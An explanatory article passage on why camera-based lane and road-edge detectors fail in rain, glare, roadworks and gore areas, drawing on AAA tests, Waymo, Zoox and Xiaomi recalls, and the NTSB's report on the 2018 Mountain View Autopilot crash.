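AAA, the American motoring association, tested lane keeping in simulated rain. The cars left their lane 69% of the time, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Keeping Assistance Performance Impeded* (2021). A car dealer's blog post, RK Motors' *Driver-assistance technology can fail in rain, leading to crashes in AAA study*, puts the figure in good conditions at 37%. If that is correct, the rain added 32 percentage points, and more than half of the lane departures would have happened without it.

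AAA also tested only one effect of rain, which was water on the windscreen. AAA's engineering director told ABC News, in a report carried by Good Morning America, that a nozzle above the windscreen sprayed it with water from a tank on the car. The road stayed dry, so the road markings kept their normal brightness while the camera's view deteriorated. Training on images taken through wet glass might recover some of this loss, but AAA could not retrain the four cars' detectors to find out.

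Rain on the road causes a different problem at night. Reflective markings normally send headlight beams back towards the car. *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019) explains that water covering a conventional marking bends the light differently from air, and much of the light reflects away from the camera. This reduces the marking's contrast in the image, particularly at longer distances. Training can teach a detector to use faint contrast, but it can't recover a line that the camera didn't record. Markings designed to reflect in the wet, or a sensor that doesn't depend on reflected headlights, would address the cause more directly.

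### Recalls over poles, gates, roadworks and centre lines

Recall documents describe faults in more detail than road tests do, but their purpose is to identify a safety defect and its remedy, not to explain how a network was trained. One of the clearest documents concerns an empty Waymo robotaxi that hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, while pulling over to collect a passenger. The alley's poles stood at road level, not behind a kerb, and yellow lines marked the path for vehicles.

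Waymo recalled 672 vehicles the following month. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo said such a collision required several conditions at once. The pole had to be in the vehicle's intended path and within the boundaries of the road. The software had to give it a low damage score, a rating of how harmful a collision would be. And the map had to lack a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.

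The vehicle had therefore detected the pole but scored its importance wrongly, and the map didn't keep the vehicle away from it. Waymo corrected both the scoring and the map. More varied training images might have improved the score if a trained network produced it, but they couldn't have added the missing edge to the map. A detector of physical edges might not have helped either, because the pole had no kerb in front of it. This is one of the cases where lane markings and physical edges indicate different safe areas, and the yellow lines were the better cue.

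In May 2025, Waymo announced a recall of 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers across a road. It had already updated the software by the end of 2024. The road's edges usually continue past a gate, so a detector could trace them correctly and the way ahead could still appear clear in its output. Avoiding these collisions depends on detecting obstacles and drivable area. Chains are thin and many training sets probably contain few of them, so more images of chains and gates could plausibly have helped, but the recall doesn't establish that a lack of images was the cause.

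Roadworks can also make the permanent road layout misleading. In March 2025, three people died in Anhui, China, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier where roadworks had diverted traffic to the other side of an expressway. Xiaomi said its driver-assistance system was steering the car until seconds before the crash, when it warned of an obstacle and the driver took over. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s because the system might not adequately recognise, warn of or respond to some extreme situations on highways.

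The public description of the defect doesn't show whether the cause was missing training images, a late warning or poor planning. If the detector followed the permanent lane because its training images included few diversions, more images of roadworks might have helped. If it found the obstacle but left the driver too little time, a longer detection range or an earlier decision to slow down would have mattered more.

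A vehicle can also cross a line it has correctly detected. In December 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because they could cross the yellow centre line near intersections. This behaviour is consistent with a planning fault, such as software that permits a wide turn into the opposite lane. If so, preventing it would have required a stricter rule about when the vehicle may cross the centre line, not more varied training images of centre lines.

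### The Mountain View crash

The strongest official evidence that a production car misidentified its lane comes from a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the speed and steering of a Model X on a highway. Where an exit split from the highway, the car moved left into the gore area, the paved triangle between the two roads. It then accelerated and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph.

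In its 2020 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and into the gore because of limitations in the vision system's software, and had given the driver no warning. The NTSB also blamed the driver's lack of response, which it attributed to overreliance on Autopilot and probable distraction by a game on his phone. Tesla's collision-avoidance systems weren't designed to detect the barrier and didn't.

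A gore is difficult for a lane detector because it has painted lines on both sides, as a lane does, and near its tip it may be hard to tell from a lane that is beginning to widen. Worn paint can make this worse by leaving the line along the wrong side of the gore clearer than the line the car should follow. Worn markings may have contributed to the Mountain View crash, but the NTSB attributed it to the broader limitation of the software.

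The driver had told relatives that the car had steered towards the same barrier before. Repeated errors at one location are consistent with a particular arrangement of lines confusing the detector, but they don't show whether the training set lacked that arrangement. Of the cases described here, this is probably the one that more varied images would have been most likely to prevent. Those images would need to show exits with different combinations of fresh and faded lines, labelled with the lane that continues. Pooling images of ordinary highways would help little, because on most of them the clearest pair of lines marks the correct lane.

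Better lane detection wouldn't have fixed the other faults. Even with the same lane detector, a system that checked the driver's attention more effectively or braked for the barrier could have prevented the death or reduced the force of the crash.

### Sun glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in low-visibility conditions that included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Each car had been using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that is more capable than Autopilot but still requires the driver's supervision. NHTSA set out to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

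NHTSA's question applies to any camera-based detector, although the crashes don't show how road-edge detection performed on its own, and opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect. Training on foggy roads can help when fog lowers contrast but leaves a faint edge in the image, as it did in the experiments with generated weather. But if low sun saturates the part of the image that contains the edge, a detector can't recover the edge's position from that frame, however many images it was trained on. Software might estimate the position from earlier frames or a map, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the car moves on.

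Engineers can still use images of glare to train a network to recognise when its view is too poor, so that the car slows down or alerts the driver in time. For this purpose, the label should indicate that the edge isn't visible. CULane instead labels hidden lines from context, which teaches a network to infer where they are. This helps when a lorry briefly covers a marking but is risky when the camera can see almost nothing.
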